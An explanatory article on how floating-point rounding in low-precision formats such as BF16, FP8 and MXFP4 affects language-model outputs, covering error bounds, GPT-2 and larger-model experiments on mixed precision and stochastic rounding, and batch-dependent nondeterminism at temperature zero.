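# Rounding Errors in Low-Precision AI: When They Change Outputs and Evaluations Miss It

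## How floating-point numbers round, overflow and underflow

Almost all computers use floating-point arithmetic to calculate with real numbers. It works like scientific notation, storing a few leading digits of a number and, separately, a power of two that sets its size. Most real numbers need more digits than the machine keeps, so it stores a nearby number that fits. The difference between the two is a rounding error.

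Programs for science and engineering mostly use 64 or 32 bits per number, and rounding seldom causes trouble at that precision. A large language model, the kind of neural network behind a chatbot, holds billions of numbers (its weights) and multiplies by them again for every piece of text it writes. Shorter numbers take less memory and move faster. Boldo, Jeannerod and colleagues (2023) point out in their survey *Floating-point arithmetic* that a processor could move eight 16-bit numbers to or from memory in the time it takes to move one 128-bit number. Developers therefore train and run models with 16, 8 or even 4 bits per number. Boldo and colleagues also warn that overflow, underflow and a total loss of accuracy, which are rare in 64-bit arithmetic, can happen very quickly in small formats.

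### How a computer stores and rounds a number

A floating-point number has three parts: a sign, an exponent and a significand. Its value is the significand, a number from 1 up to 2, times two to the power of the exponent. The exponent sets the format's range and the significand sets its precision. In binary, the first digit of the significand is always 1, so the hardware leaves it out and gains one bit of precision without using more storage.

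A floating-point format is a fixed way of dividing up a number's bits. FP32, the standard 32-bit format, has 8 exponent bits and 24 significant bits, counting the implicit leading bit. FP16 has 5 and 11. BF16, developed at Google Brain, has 8 and 8. It is FP32 with the last 16 bits cut off, so it has the same range but much less precision. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares the two 16-bit formats by the first number above 1 that each can hold, which is about 1.001 in FP16 and 1.008 in BF16. BF16's gap above 1 is eight times as wide. BF16 still became the standard for training large models because its range makes overflow and underflow so unlikely.

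BF16 stores 0.1 as 0.10009765625, which is about 0.1% too high. The number 0.1 equals 1.6 × 2⁻⁴, but BF16 can represent the 1.6 only in steps of 1/128, and the nearest step is 205/128. The gap between neighboring numbers doubles at every power of two. From 1 to 2 the gap is 1/128, and from 256 to 512 it is 2, so BF16 cannot represent 257.

The usual rule is to round to the nearest representable number and break ties by choosing the neighbor whose last bit is zero. In a format's normal range, the relative error of one such rounding never exceeds the unit roundoff, u, which is 2⁻ᵖ for a format with p significant bits. Below its smallest normal value, a format has no smaller exponents, so it uses evenly spaced subnormal numbers, which have fewer significant bits as they approach zero. Some hardware replaces subnormals with zero.

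The 8-bit formats are named for how they divide their bits. E4M3 has 4 exponent bits and 3 stored significand bits, and E5M2 has 5 and 2. *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (2022) recommends E4M3 for weights and activations (the intermediate values a network computes) and E5M2 for gradients (the values training uses to adjust the weights).

A four-bit MXFP4 element can have only the magnitudes 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. The nonzero magnitudes span a factor of 12, as *Training LLMs with MXFP4* (2025) notes, so the format uses a shared scale to extend its range. *Microscaling Data Formats for Deep Learning* (2023) defines a block as a group of elements and one scale that multiplies them all. In MXFP4, the block has 32 elements and the scale is a power of two stored in 8 bits.

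Suppose the largest number in an MXFP4 block is 0.3. The conversion rule in *Simulation of Custom-Precision OCP MX Block Floating-Point Formats and Arithmetic* (Islam and Mikaitis, 2026) divides the largest power of two not above 0.3, which is 0.25, by the largest power of two an element can hold, which is 4. This gives a scale of 0.0625. Dividing 0.3 by the scale gives 4.8, which rounds to 4 and converts back to 0.25. A value of 0.01 in the same block becomes 0.16 and rounds to zero. NVIDIA's variant, NVFP4, reduces these errors by using blocks of 16 numbers and an E4M3 scale. *MXCode* (2026) lists NVFP4 at 4.5 bits per number including the scale, compared with 4.25 for MXFP4.

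*Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (Khattak and Mikaitis, 2025) lists the precision and range of all these formats, and the unit roundoff follows from the precision.

| Format | Significant bits | Unit roundoff u | Largest value | Smallest normal value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 24 | 2⁻²⁴ ≈ 0.00000006 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 2⁻¹²⁶ ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ |
| FP16 | 11 | 2⁻¹¹ ≈ 0.0005 | 65,504 | 2⁻¹⁴ ≈ 0.00006 |
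| BF16 | 8 | 2⁻⁸ ≈ 0.004 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 2⁻¹²⁶ ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ |
| FP8 E4M3 | 4 | 2⁻⁴ ≈ 0.06 | 448 | 2⁻⁶ ≈ 0.016 |
| FP8 E5M2 | 3 | 2⁻³ = 0.125 | 57,344 | 2⁻¹⁴ ≈ 0.00006 |
| MXFP4 (one element, before scaling) | 2 | 2⁻² = 0.25 | 6 | 1 |

### The standard model, and where single operations go wrong

Error analysis usually starts from one assumption about the machine. The numerical analyst Nicholas Higham sets it out in *Floating Point Arithmetic* (2002), a chapter of a textbook on numerical accuracy, under the name of the standard model:

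fl(a op b) = (a op b)(1 + δ), with |δ| ≤ u

Here op is addition, subtraction, multiplication or division, and fl(…) is the result the machine returns. Each operation gives the exact answer times a factor within u of 1. In FP16, that means an error of at most 0.05% per operation, as long as the result stays within the format's range. This error is harmless for one operation on exact inputs, but problems arise when operations follow one another or when a result leaves the range.

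Absorption occurs when one number is so small relative to another that adding it leaves the larger number unchanged. In BF16, 256 + 1 gives 256, because the exact answer lies halfway between 256 and 258 and the tie rounds to 256. A program that counts up by ones therefore stalls at 256 in BF16 and at 2,048 in FP16.

Stochastic rounding is one way to avoid this problem. It rounds a number up or down at random, with odds that depend on how near each neighboring value is, so that the error is zero on average. In the counting example, 257 would become 256 or 258 with equal odds, and the count would keep rising at the right average speed. The drawback is that a single rounding can be off by up to a whole gap between neighboring values, while rounding to nearest is off by at most half a gap (Chatelain and de Oliveira Castro, 2026, *Stochastic Rounding in Low-Precision Transformer Inference*).

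Cancellation occurs when a program subtracts two nearly equal numbers that have already been rounded. BF16 stores 1.01 as 1.0078125, an error of 0.2%. Subtracting 1 then gives 0.0078125 instead of 0.01, a result 22% too small. The subtraction itself is exact, because the two numbers are close enough, but it removes the leading digits that were correct, so the earlier rounding error becomes a much larger share of the result.

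In FP16, multiplying 300 by 300 overflows to infinity because the answer, 90,000, is above the format's maximum of 65,504. BF16 returns 90,112, which is slightly off but usable. E4M3 has no infinity, so hardware designers have to choose what an oversized value becomes. *Golden Ruler* (Vasilev, 2026) shows that 1,000 becomes 448 under the convention of AMD's chips and "not a number" (NaN) in Google's JAX software, both of which the standard permits.

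Underflow can occur in a language model's attention step, which decides how much weight each earlier word gets. This step produces probabilities, which fast implementations convert to E4M3. The smallest positive E4M3 number is 2⁻⁹, so any probability below 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.001, becomes zero (*ZYFA*, 2026). If 2,000 earlier words each get a weight of 0.0005, the weights add up to 1 before conversion and 0 afterward. Programmers avoid this by multiplying the probabilities by a constant before converting them. *P-Cast Precision in FP8 Attention* (2026) finds that a factor of 2⁸ is optimal, which lowers the cutoff to 2⁻¹⁸.

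Unlike in exact arithmetic, a floating-point sum can also depend on the order of addition. Khattak and Mikaitis had the 64-bit matrix unit of NVIDIA's A100, a data-center chip, add 1, 2⁻⁵³ and 2⁻⁵³. The 64-bit format has 53 significant bits, so adding either small number to 1 rounds back to 1. When the unit added the two small numbers first, their sum was large enough to change the result to 1 + 2⁻⁵². Every other order gave exactly 1.

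### Forward error, backward error and condition number

There are two ways to measure the error in a computed result. The forward error is the distance between the computed answer and the true one. The backward error is the smallest change to the input that would make the computed answer exactly right.

Course notes on Netlib, a public collection of numerical software, illustrate forward and backward error with the square root of 2. Suppose a program returns 1.4. The true root is 1.41421…, so the forward error is about 0.0142. But 1.4 is the exact square root of 1.96, so the backward error is 0.04, the difference between 1.96 and 2. The relative forward error is about 1%, and the relative backward error is 2%.

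The condition number is the ratio of the relative change in a function's output to a small relative change in its input. For the square root it is one half, so the 2% change in the input became a 1% change in the output. For the exponential function eˣ it is the absolute value of x, so at x = 20 an input error of 0.1% becomes an output error of about 2%. In the cancellation example above, the subtraction multiplied the 0.2% error in 1.01 by 101. *What Is Backward Error?* (Higham, 2020) gives the rule of thumb that the forward error is at most about the condition number times the backward error.

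A longer format reduces backward error, which comes from the arithmetic, but it doesn't change the condition number, which is a property of the problem.

### How errors grow in long sums

Nearly all the work in a neural network consists of sums of products, a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ. Each multiplication rounds once and so does each addition, which means that a product early in the sum passes through as many as n roundings. Every rounding multiplies it by some factor 1 + δ. If all the errors point the same way and have their full size, the n factors together differ from 1 by at most

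γₙ = nu / (1 − nu), for nu < 1

In the classical worst-case bound, the computed sum of the products aᵢbᵢ is the exact sum for inputs aᵢ that differ from the real ones by a relative amount of at most γₙ, so γₙ bounds the backward error. The bound on the relative forward error is γₙ multiplied by the ratio of the sum of |aᵢbᵢ| to the absolute value of the true sum. This ratio is 1 when all the products have the same sign and grows without limit as they cancel.

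In short formats, the bound soon becomes useless as n grows. For BF16, nu reaches 1 at n = 256, beyond which the formula gives no bound. GPT-2, an early language model, has sums of 3,072 products. The worst-case bound could not guarantee even one correct digit in FP16 sums of a thousand terms, yet machine learning in FP16 worked. Higham and Mary (2019) addressed this mismatch in *A New Approach to Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis*.

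Their explanation is that positive and negative errors partly cancel. Assuming that individual rounding errors are independent and have mean zero, they proved that n roundings change a product by at most about λ√n·u, with a probability of at least 1 − 2exp(−λ²(1 − u)²/2), which is 99.9% for λ = 4. The guarantee for a whole sum is weaker because any of its n terms might exceed the limit, but in practice the bound failed much less often than the guarantee allows. In 5,000 single-precision runs on random data between 0 and 1, the bound with λ = 1 failed once. In FP16, with a thousand terms or more, the measured error was around 0.01, close to √n·u.

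Rounding errors are not random, and numerical analysts have long disagreed about whether to treat them as random. Ipsen and Zhou (2019) mention this objection in *Probabilistic Error Analysis for Inner Products* but still derive bounds that grow with √n, one of which does not assume that the errors are independent. Higham and Mary found two cases where their own assumption, that rounding errors are random with mean zero, fails. The first is a very long sum of positive terms, where the total becomes so large that adding a new term no longer changes it. Each lost term is an error in the same direction, so the mean error is no longer zero. This began after about a million terms in FP32 and about ten thousand in FP16. The second case is a sum of identical terms, where every addition makes exactly the same error while the total stays between two consecutive powers of two, so the errors accumulate.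 In *Sharper Probabilistic Backward Error Analysis for Basic Linear Algebra Kernels*, Higham and Mary also proved tighter bounds for data whose mean is zero or small.

So √n·u is the better estimate for ordinary data, but only nu is safe. Both apply to sums of products. A language model applies nonlinear functions between its sums, and Chatelain and de Oliveira Castro note that the √n bounds do not extend across these functions.

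### How a language model produces a token

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Almost all current models are transformers, and *Numerical stability analysis of large language models* (Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps of their computation.

The model first looks up a vector, which is a list of numbers, for each token of the prompt. The vectors then go through a stack of blocks. Each block has two parts, attention and a feedforward network, and each part computes a correction that the model adds to the vector it started from. The running total through the whole stack is called the residual stream.

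The model normalizes the vector before each part by dividing it by its own length and multiplying it by learned factors, which keeps the numbers in a moderate range. Attention then uses matrix multiplication to make a query, a key and a value vector for every token. To score two tokens, it multiplies each entry of one token's query by the matching entry of the other's key, adds the products, and divides the sum by a constant. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted sum of the values. A token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. The feedforward part processes each vector separately, multiplying it by a matrix, applying a simple nonlinear function to every entry, and multiplying the result by a second matrix.

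After the last block, one more matrix multiplication gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. Softmax converts them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(yᵢ) / (exp(y₁) + exp(y₂) + … )

where yᵢ is the logit of token i. Exponentials grow so fast that in FP16 a logit of 12 is already enough for overflow. Programs therefore subtract the largest logit from all of them first, which leaves the probabilities unchanged on paper, though in a short format a score far enough below the top still comes out as exactly zero.

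In the last step, the program chooses a token. In greedy decoding, or temperature zero, it takes the token with the highest score, called a logit. Otherwise it draws one at random according to the probabilities. It then adds the token to the text and repeats the process, so one different choice changes the input to every later step. Small errors matter most when two logits are close. Between 16 and 32, adjacent BF16 values are 0.125 apart, so logits of 20.10 and 20.15 both round to 20.125 and their order is lost.

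Researchers often compare two versions of a model by measuring how much their next-token probabilities differ, usually with the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. For probabilities pᵢ from one version and qᵢ from the other, it is the sum over all tokens of pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ). It is zero when the two agree everywhere and positive otherwise, and swapping the two versions generally changes its value. The output can change even when the divergence is small. If one version gives two tokens 51% and 49%, and the other gives them 49% and 51%, the divergence is only 0.0008 (with natural logarithms), but greedy decoding picks a different token. Moving from 90% and 10% to 70% and 30% gives a much larger divergence, 0.116, but greedy decoding picks the same token.

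### Where the short formats are

Low precision can enter this computation in three places: the stored weights, the numbers the chip multiplies, and the running sums of the products.

Quantization stores trained weights in fewer bits by rounding them to a coarse grid. This happens once, before anyone uses the model, so every answer is computed with the same rounded weights. The operands of a multiplication may have even fewer bits than the stored numbers, and activations are also rounded at this step, separately for each input. Two E4M3 operands can each be off by 6%, so their product can be off by about 13%. The rounding error in the running sum is tiny by comparison only if the sum uses a longer format.

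Budzinskiy and colleagues describe the common practice as rounding the operands aggressively but using more bits for the sums and for nonlinear functions such as softmax. One chip design, *MXFormer* (2026), keeps all weights and most activations in MXFP4 but computes softmax, normalization and the attention sums in BF16.

The precision of the running sum depends on the chip. An exact sum over a block of 32 E4M3 products would need 43 bits, and the industry standard for these formats lets the manufacturer choose both the precision and the order of addition, according to Islam and Mikaitis. Khattak and Mikaitis worked out how NVIDIA's chips add by feeding them carefully chosen numbers. When adding products, the H100's FP8 unit keeps 13 bits after the binary point, and that of its successor, the B200, keeps 25. Adding 2⁻¹⁴ to 1 therefore gives 1 on the H100 and the exact sum on the B200.

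They also found that on the older V100, two tiny terms added to the product 2.25 could be lost or kept, depending on whether the 2.25 came from 1.5 × 1.5 or from 1 × 2.25. These units add several products at once and often cut off the extra bits rather than round to nearest as the standard model does, so the bounds above describe them only approximately.

### What makes an error silent

An error is silent when the program reports nothing wrong and the output looks plausible. Most processors follow the IEEE 754 standard, under which an overflow or an invalid operation by default sets a flag and the program continues, so errors can easily be silent. Boldo and colleagues say that checking these flags on modern processors without a large loss of speed is "almost hopeless". Ordinary rounding has a flag too, but nearly every operation would set it.

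Some numerical failures are easy to notice. A NaN spreads through every sum it enters, and the model soon produces nothing usable. A value clamped to 448 or a small probability that has become zero produces no such obvious sign. Softmax turns any finite list of logits into valid probabilities, however wrong the logits are, and the program then picks a token that may read normally.

A rounding error occurs when a chip working as designed returns a number close to the exact answer because the format cannot represent that answer. A faulty chip returns a result that its specification forbids, as Intel's Pentium processor did for certain divisions in the 1990s. Such faults are not rounding errors, and neither are ordinary programming mistakes.

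## What rounding-error bounds predict for GPT-2, and what was measured

GPT-2 is a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2019. The smallest version has 12 blocks and works with vectors of 768 numbers. The largest, GPT-2 XL, has 48 blocks and vectors of 1,600 numbers. Both are small enough by today's standards that researchers can simulate their arithmetic at any precision, and they have the same basic structure as later models. This makes GPT-2 convenient for comparing the bounds of rounding-error theory with measured errors.

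### One sum of 3,072 products

In the smallest GPT-2, the first matrix of each feedforward part expands the vector from 768 numbers to 3,072. After a nonlinear function called GELU, the second matrix reduces it back to 768. Each output of the second multiplication is a sum of 3,072 products, the longest sum in the model.

If the chip keeps the running total in BF16, nu is 3,072/256 = 12, far past the point where the worst-case formula stops giving a bound. Multiplying out 3,072 factors of 1 + u does give an error limit, but it is about 160,000 times the sum of the products' absolute values, which is too large to be useful. The probabilistic estimate √n·u is about 0.22, so if the rounding errors behave like random ones, the total could easily be off by a fifth of that sum.

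With the running total in FP32, nu is about 0.00018, so even in the worst case the additions contribute an error of less than 0.02% of the sum of absolute values.

Real kernels, the routines that multiply matrices on a chip, mostly keep the total in FP32. Chatelain and de Oliveira Castro note that a nominally BF16 kernel may store its numbers in BF16 but add up the products in FP32. *LampAttention* (Budzinskiy, Gloser and colleagues, 2026) calls 32-bit accumulation the standard, conservative strategy. The FP8 unit of NVIDIA's H100 keeps the total at a precision between FP8 and FP32.

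Even when the total is kept in FP32, rounding the operands to BF16 can change each product by about 0.8%, more than forty times the worst-case error from the additions.

### Why the bounds grow exponentially with depth

A bound for one sum covers only one step of a long computation. Suppose the vector entering an attention or feedforward layer has an error of size e. The residual stream carries this error forward, and the output that the layer adds to the stream changes by at most Le, where L is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a change in its input. The error after the layer is therefore at most (1 + L)e, plus the error from the layer's own rounding.

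These factors multiply from part to part. If L were 1 everywhere, the bound would double 24 times in the smallest GPT-2, which has two parts in each of its 12 blocks. An error of 2⁻²⁴, from one FP32 rounding, could then grow to 1. In GPT-2 XL the bound would double 96 times, growing by a factor of about 8 × 10²⁸.

Such a bound is valid but very pessimistic. It assumes that every part magnifies the error by the largest possible factor, which would require the error to point in the worst direction each time. It also tracks the absolute size of the error, although the residual stream usually grows as the parts add their corrections. An error of 1 matters much less in a vector of length 1,000 than in one of length 10.

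Budzinskiy and colleagues include this growth in their analysis of transformer inference. For a feedforward part, their bound multiplies the incoming error by roughly

1 + (8/7) · W · κ

where W is the size of the part's two weight matrices multiplied together, 8/7 is an upper limit on the slope of the GELU function, and κ measures how strongly the normalization step responds to an absolute change in its input. Normalization divides the vector by its length, so κ falls as the residual stream gets longer. With large weights and a short stream, errors grow quickly. With a long stream the factor stays close to 1.

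Since GPT-2, developers have initialized the matrices that write into the residual stream with smaller weights, scaled down by a factor that depends on the model's depth. This does not slow the growth of relative error if the stream shrinks in proportion to the weights. If halving those weights also halves the length of the stream, then W halves and κ doubles, so their product stays the same and the relative error grows as before. Budzinskiy and colleagues confirmed this in experiments with GPT-2, which tested how the error scales with the weights, not whether the bound is close to the actual error. The rule fails if the rescaling changes the way the stream grows, as it would if the corrections became so small that the original token vector made up most of the total.

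### Bounds for the parts of a transformer

The same analysis assigns a separate precision to each of four jobs: the operands of matrix products, the running sums, the nonlinear functions, and the residual stream as the program stores it between blocks. It assumes that the operands are by far the coarsest. For a feedforward part with GELU, the error limit is

5.25 u(functions) + 4.5 u(operands) + 1.25 γ₇₆₈ + γ₃₀₇₂

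times the output one would get by making every weight and input positive. The two γ terms are the worst-case bounds for the sums in the two matrix products. With BF16 operands and FP32 for everything else, the operands contribute 0.0176 and all the other terms together 0.00024. Nearly 99% of the bound comes from rounding the operands, so a longer format for the sums would hardly improve it.

Softmax is more sensitive, because a small relative error in large scores can change the probabilities a lot. Two equal scores of 20 should each get a probability of 50%, but if one is 1% too high and the other 1% too low, the probabilities become 60% and 40%. With scores of 100, the same errors give 88% and 12%. Softmax is most sensitive when one option has about half of the probability and least sensitive when one option has nearly all of it. Subtracting the largest score first, as programs do to avoid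 overflow, makes the result at most four times as sensitive to errors in the scores.

The worst-case bound for softmax usually overstates the error for long prompts. It grows with the number of scores, so for a prompt of a million tokens in FP32 it allows an error of about 6%. But trained models usually put most of the attention weight on a few tokens. The other exponentials are so small that adding them leaves the running sum unchanged, which is called absorption. Little is lost, because they contribute hardly anything to the true sum. In an example with a million tokens of which 100 matter, Budzinskiy and colleagues find an error of about 140u, or less than 0.001% in FP32, instead of a million times u. This depends on the order of addition, because a large term has to come early enough to absorb the rest. Many attention heads do put most of their weight on the first few tokens of a prompt.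 When the weight falls on the most recent tokens, the program can add in reverse.

GPT-2 normalizes vectors with LayerNorm, which subtracts the average of the entries before dividing by the length. Many later models use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction, mainly to save computation. RMSNorm keeps the relative rounding error of every entry within a small bound that holds for any input, while the subtraction in LayerNorm adds an error that depends on the values in the vector.

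Trained models often produce vectors in which one entry is far larger than the rest. If the other 767 entries of a GPT-2 vector are each about 4% of the outlier, the extra error in LayerNorm can reach about 15u, measured against the largest entry. In FP32 this is less than one part in a million. In BF16 it would be nearly 6%, which is larger than the small entries. RMSNorm isn't better in every respect, though. Budzinskiy and colleagues compared how much the two functions magnify errors already in their input, and neither was always better.

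All these bounds leave out overflow, and they treat every rounding error as if it could take its worst value.

### How the next operation decides which errors matter

Attention scores go directly into softmax, so the effect of an error in a score depends on how much softmax magnifies it. *LAMP* (Budzinskiy, Gloser and colleagues, 2026) uses this to save work. Its method, look-ahead mixed precision, computes all attention scores with a low-precision running sum, uses them to get approximate attention weights, and then recomputes in FP32 only the scores whose errors softmax would magnify most.

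Suppose a score y has the attention weight z. A small change in y moves a total of 2z(1 − z) times that change between the weights. The absolute error in y is roughly proportional to its size, so LAMP recomputes a score when

2z(1 − z)|y| > τ

where τ is a threshold, set to 0.1 in the main experiment. A score of 10 with a weight of 0.5 gives 5, so the program recomputes it. A score of 3 with a weight of 0.001 gives 0.006 and can stay as it is. So can a score of 12 with a weight of 0.9999, because a token that already has nearly all the weight will keep it after a small change.

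The researchers tested this on GPT-2 XL with 100 sequences of 1,024 tokens of web text. They measured the KL divergence of the model's next-token probabilities from those of a version that used FP32 throughout. With BF16 running sums, recomputing 0.9% of the scores gave about the same divergence as using running sums with 11 significant bits, the precision of FP16, and no recomputation. Recomputing 1.6% of the scores reduced the divergence by a factor of 83, and recomputing 7.6% reduced it by a factor of 385.

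The choice of scores was essential. Recomputing the same number of randomly chosen scores had no effect. Recomputing the scores that are individually worst-conditioned also failed. In these sums, large positive and negative products nearly cancel, and classical analysis would rank them first for recomputing because their relative error is largest.

A large relative error limit for a score does not imply a large error in the output. Suppose two scores are each a sum of products whose absolute values add up to 10. The products in the first nearly cancel, giving a score of 0.01, while the second score is 8. The relative error limit is 800 times larger for the first score, but the absolute error limit is the same for both, and softmax responds to absolute differences between scores. The first token gets about 0.03% as much weight as the second, so the error in its score hardly affects the output.

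These errors barely changed the results of ordinary tests. With only five significant bits in the running sums and no recomputation, GPT-2 XL's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose 0.6%, from 17.41 to 17.52. Perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, is the exponential of the average loss, where each token's loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Lower is better. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, fell from 56.1% to 55.8%. Each attention score in GPT-2 is a sum of 64 products, so nu was 2 and the worst-case formula gave no bound.

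### Stochastic rounding in the feedforward layers and at the output

LAMP varies the precision but always rounds to nearest. Chatelain and de Oliveira Castro compared rounding to nearest with stochastic rounding at each precision. They used DistilGPT-2, a compressed GPT-2 that has six blocks and the same vectors of 768 numbers and sums of 3,072 products as GPT-2. Their software rounded every elementary operation in a chosen part of the model to a given number of significant bits, including each addition to a running total, and left the rest at FP32 precision. This is harsher than a real BF16 kernel, which keeps its totals in FP32.

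For the sums of 3,072 products, the theoretical error limit is lower for stochastic rounding than for rounding to nearest. The paper defines u as the gap between neighboring numbers above 1, which is twice the usual unit roundoff. At high precision, the worst-case limit for rounding to nearest is about 1,537u, and the limit for stochastic rounding, which holds with 95% probability, is about 248u. At 11 significant bits, the limits are 3.5 and 0.24 times the sum of absolute values, respectively. At six bits, both are too large to be useful, at about 5 × 10²⁰ for rounding to nearest and 20 for stochastic rounding.

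The table gives the perplexities that Chatelain and de Oliveira Castro measured on a short Wikipedia text. The reference value, with everything in FP32, was 62.51.

| Where the low precision applied | Significant bits | Rounding to nearest | Stochastic rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| All feedforward layers | 6 | 137.93 | 71.97 |
| Only the 3,072-product sums | 6 | 79.64 | 66.24 |
| Output layer | 6 | 519 | 5,054 |
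| All feedforward layers | 8 | 63.75 | 62.69 |
| Output layer | 8 | 93.60 | 135.56 |
| Whole model | 8 | 97.68 | 139.27 |

At six bits in the feedforward layers, perplexity was 1.15 times the reference with stochastic rounding and 2.21 times with rounding to nearest. But at the output layer, which computes the logits, stochastic rounding was about ten times worse than rounding to nearest.

The eight-bit rows can be compared with the calculation for BF16, which has the same precision. Keeping only the 3,072-product sums at eight bits, with rounding to nearest, raised the average loss by 0.0071, equivalent to a 0.7% increase in perplexity. The corresponding worst-case limit was 160,000 times the sum of absolute values. Using the same precision in the output layer raised perplexity by 50%, even though that layer's sums have only 768 products.

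Much of the difference comes from a property of softmax. If every logit changes by the same amount c, every exponential in the formula is multiplied by eᶜ, both above and below the fraction line, and the probabilities stay exactly the same. Only errors that change the differences between logits can do harm. For small errors, the KL divergence between the original and the perturbed probabilities is about

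½ Varₚ(Δ)

where Δ is the list of logit errors and Varₚ is their variance across the vocabulary, weighted by the model's own probabilities. If two tokens have 50% each and their logits are off by +0.1 and −0.1, the divergence is 0.005. If both are off by +5, it is zero.

Errors from the feedforward layers mostly shift all the logits by the same amount. At six bits, stochastic rounding in the feedforward layers' 3,072-product sums made the logits fluctuate by about 6.2 on average, more than the 4.3 from stochastic rounding in the output layer. But the feedforward fluctuations added only about 0.08 to the average loss, compared with 4.6 for the output layer. The researchers think this is probably because the feedforward errors enter a vector of 768 numbers, which makes the errors in the 50,257 logits correlated. In the output layer, each logit gets its own independent rounding errors, so the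 differences between logits also change.

Rounding to nearest does so badly in the feedforward layers because of their inputs. GELU never returns anything below about −0.17, so the numbers entering the long sums are mostly positive. Rounding errors can then have the same sign and accumulate, much as in the long positive sums where Higham and Mary found that the random-error model fails. Most of this drift is also a uniform shift, but the part that differs between logits does more harm than the random noise. At the output layer, LayerNorm has just centered the inputs on zero, so errors from rounding to nearest tend to cancel. Stochastic rounding, whose individual errors can be twice as large, does worse there.

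Chatelain and de Oliveira Castro also tested a mixture that used stochastic rounding in the last matrix product of each attention and feedforward part and rounding to nearest everywhere else. At the lowest precision they tried, the mixture had a perplexity of 69.0, compared with 96.1 for rounding to nearest throughout with the same numbers of bits.

The experiment also measured how errors build up with depth. With four significant bits in the 3,072-product sums of the first block alone, perplexity was 83 with stochastic rounding and 85 with rounding to nearest. With four bits in all six blocks, it was about 460 with stochastic rounding and 1,930 with rounding to nearest. At six bits, the extra loss from rounding in all six blocks was roughly the sum of the extra losses from each block alone under stochastic rounding, but larger than that sum under rounding to nearest.

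The evidence is narrow because the text had only 1,020 scored tokens. The simulation also kept the range of FP32, so values could not overflow or underflow as they might in a real low-precision format.

### What carries over to larger models

In *LAMP*, Budzinskiy and colleagues give two reasons why neural networks fall outside classical rounding-error analysis, which mostly deals with matrix computations and functions such as the exponential. One is that applications of networks do not seem to need very accurate results. The other is that networks are difficult to evaluate because of their structure, in which a great many simple functions feed into one another.

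The GPT-2 experiments support the point about structure. In LAMP, finding the scores worth recomputing required looking at the next operation. In DistilGPT-2, the effects of rounding different parts of attention were not additive. When the input projection, the output projection, and the score and value products ran at four bits separately, the increases in loss favored rounding to nearest, but stochastic rounding was better when the whole attention module ran at four bits.

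Backward error analysis, one of the classical tools, can fail for composed functions such as GELU. GELU has a minimum of about −0.17 at an input of about −0.75. If rounding returns a value slightly below the minimum, no input would give that value in exact arithmetic. Just above the minimum, a tiny error in the output corresponds to a much larger change in the input. The backward error therefore has no uniform bound, although the forward error is small.

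Still, classical analysis works well for the separate parts of a network. Budzinskiy and colleagues use the standard model of rounding to bound the errors in feedforward layers, RMSNorm and softmax, and these bounds are small at the precisions real kernels use. Multiplying the bounds together over a whole network causes the trouble.

The claim that networks need little accuracy is harder to judge from GPT-2. GPT-2 XL's score on ARC-Easy fell by 0.3 percentage points, but it was only 56% to begin with. The LAMP researchers suspect that GPT-2 models are too small to be confident on such tasks. They also expected their method to work better on larger models, where attention is more concentrated.

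Budzinskiy and colleagues tested larger models later in 2026 with LampAttention, a version of LAMP for the fast attention kernels that current systems use. In five models from Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, they simulated attention using four significant bits, as in E4M3, for both the running sums of the scores and the exponentials in softmax. The mixed version recomputed selected groups of scores in a 16-bit format. The rest of the model was unchanged. The table shows accuracy on MMLU, a benchmark of four-choice exam questions.

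| Model | 8-bit | 8-bit with 16-bit recomputation | 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 36.2% | 59.0% | 76.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62.6% | 78.5% | 79.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 56.3% | 74.1% | 78.4% |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 60.0% | 78.8% | 81.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 75.6% | 83.6% | 83.4% |

Gemma 3 12B lost more than half of its accuracy and scored not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Even Qwen3 32B, the least affected, lost eight points. Part of the contrast with GPT-2 XL may come from the setup, which used one fewer bit for the scores and also shortened the exponentials. But these models clearly needed more accuracy in attention than four bits provide, and how well a network tolerates rounding errors depends on the model and on where the rounding happens.

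Recomputation recovered most of the loss in four of the five models, though far more had to be recomputed than the 0.9% in GPT-2 XL. LampAttention works on groups of scores because chips multiply matrices in blocks. On MMLU, 24% to 30% of the tiles, each containing four groups, needed at least two groups recomputed. Most of the improvement came from recomputing the groups that might contain the largest score so far.

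More precision didn't always give a better result. Qwen3 32B scored slightly higher with mixed precision than with 32-bit arithmetic, and in another of the researchers' tests the pure 8-bit version beat the 32-bit one. A benchmark score can rise or fall when the arithmetic changes, so a small difference in accuracy is a poor measure of numerical error.

All of the LampAttention results are simulated, because no commercial chip adds up products in 8-bit formats. The accuracy losses in the table would occur if chips kept running sums at such low precision without recomputing anything.

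## Why the same prompt gets different answers at temperature zero

The errors in the GPT-2 experiments came from lowering the precision of the arithmetic. Rounding errors can also change from one run to the next, even when the model, chip and number format stay the same. Users of language-model services often get different answers to the same prompt at temperature zero, even though decoding is then greedy and involves no random choice.

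*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He's September 2025 post for Thinking Machines Lab, shows that the unpredictable timing of a GPU's parallel cores does not fully explain why the same prompt gets different answers at temperature zero. Timing is a common explanation because cores finish in an unpredictable order, and a floating-point sum depends on the order of addition. But timing matters only when cores add to a shared total as they finish, and the computation that produces a token normally has no such step. When a GPU multiplied the same two random BF16 matrices 1,000 times, every result was identical to the last bit.

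### How other users' requests change the order of addition

A server groups requests that arrive at about the same time into a batch and multiplies all their vectors by the same weights in one operation. Mathematically, each row of the result depends only on its own row of input. But the kernel divides the work among cores according to the batch size, which depends on traffic, and that division determines the order of addition and can change the rounding. The server would give the same answers if it received exactly the same set of requests again, but users see only their own request, so the answers look random to them.

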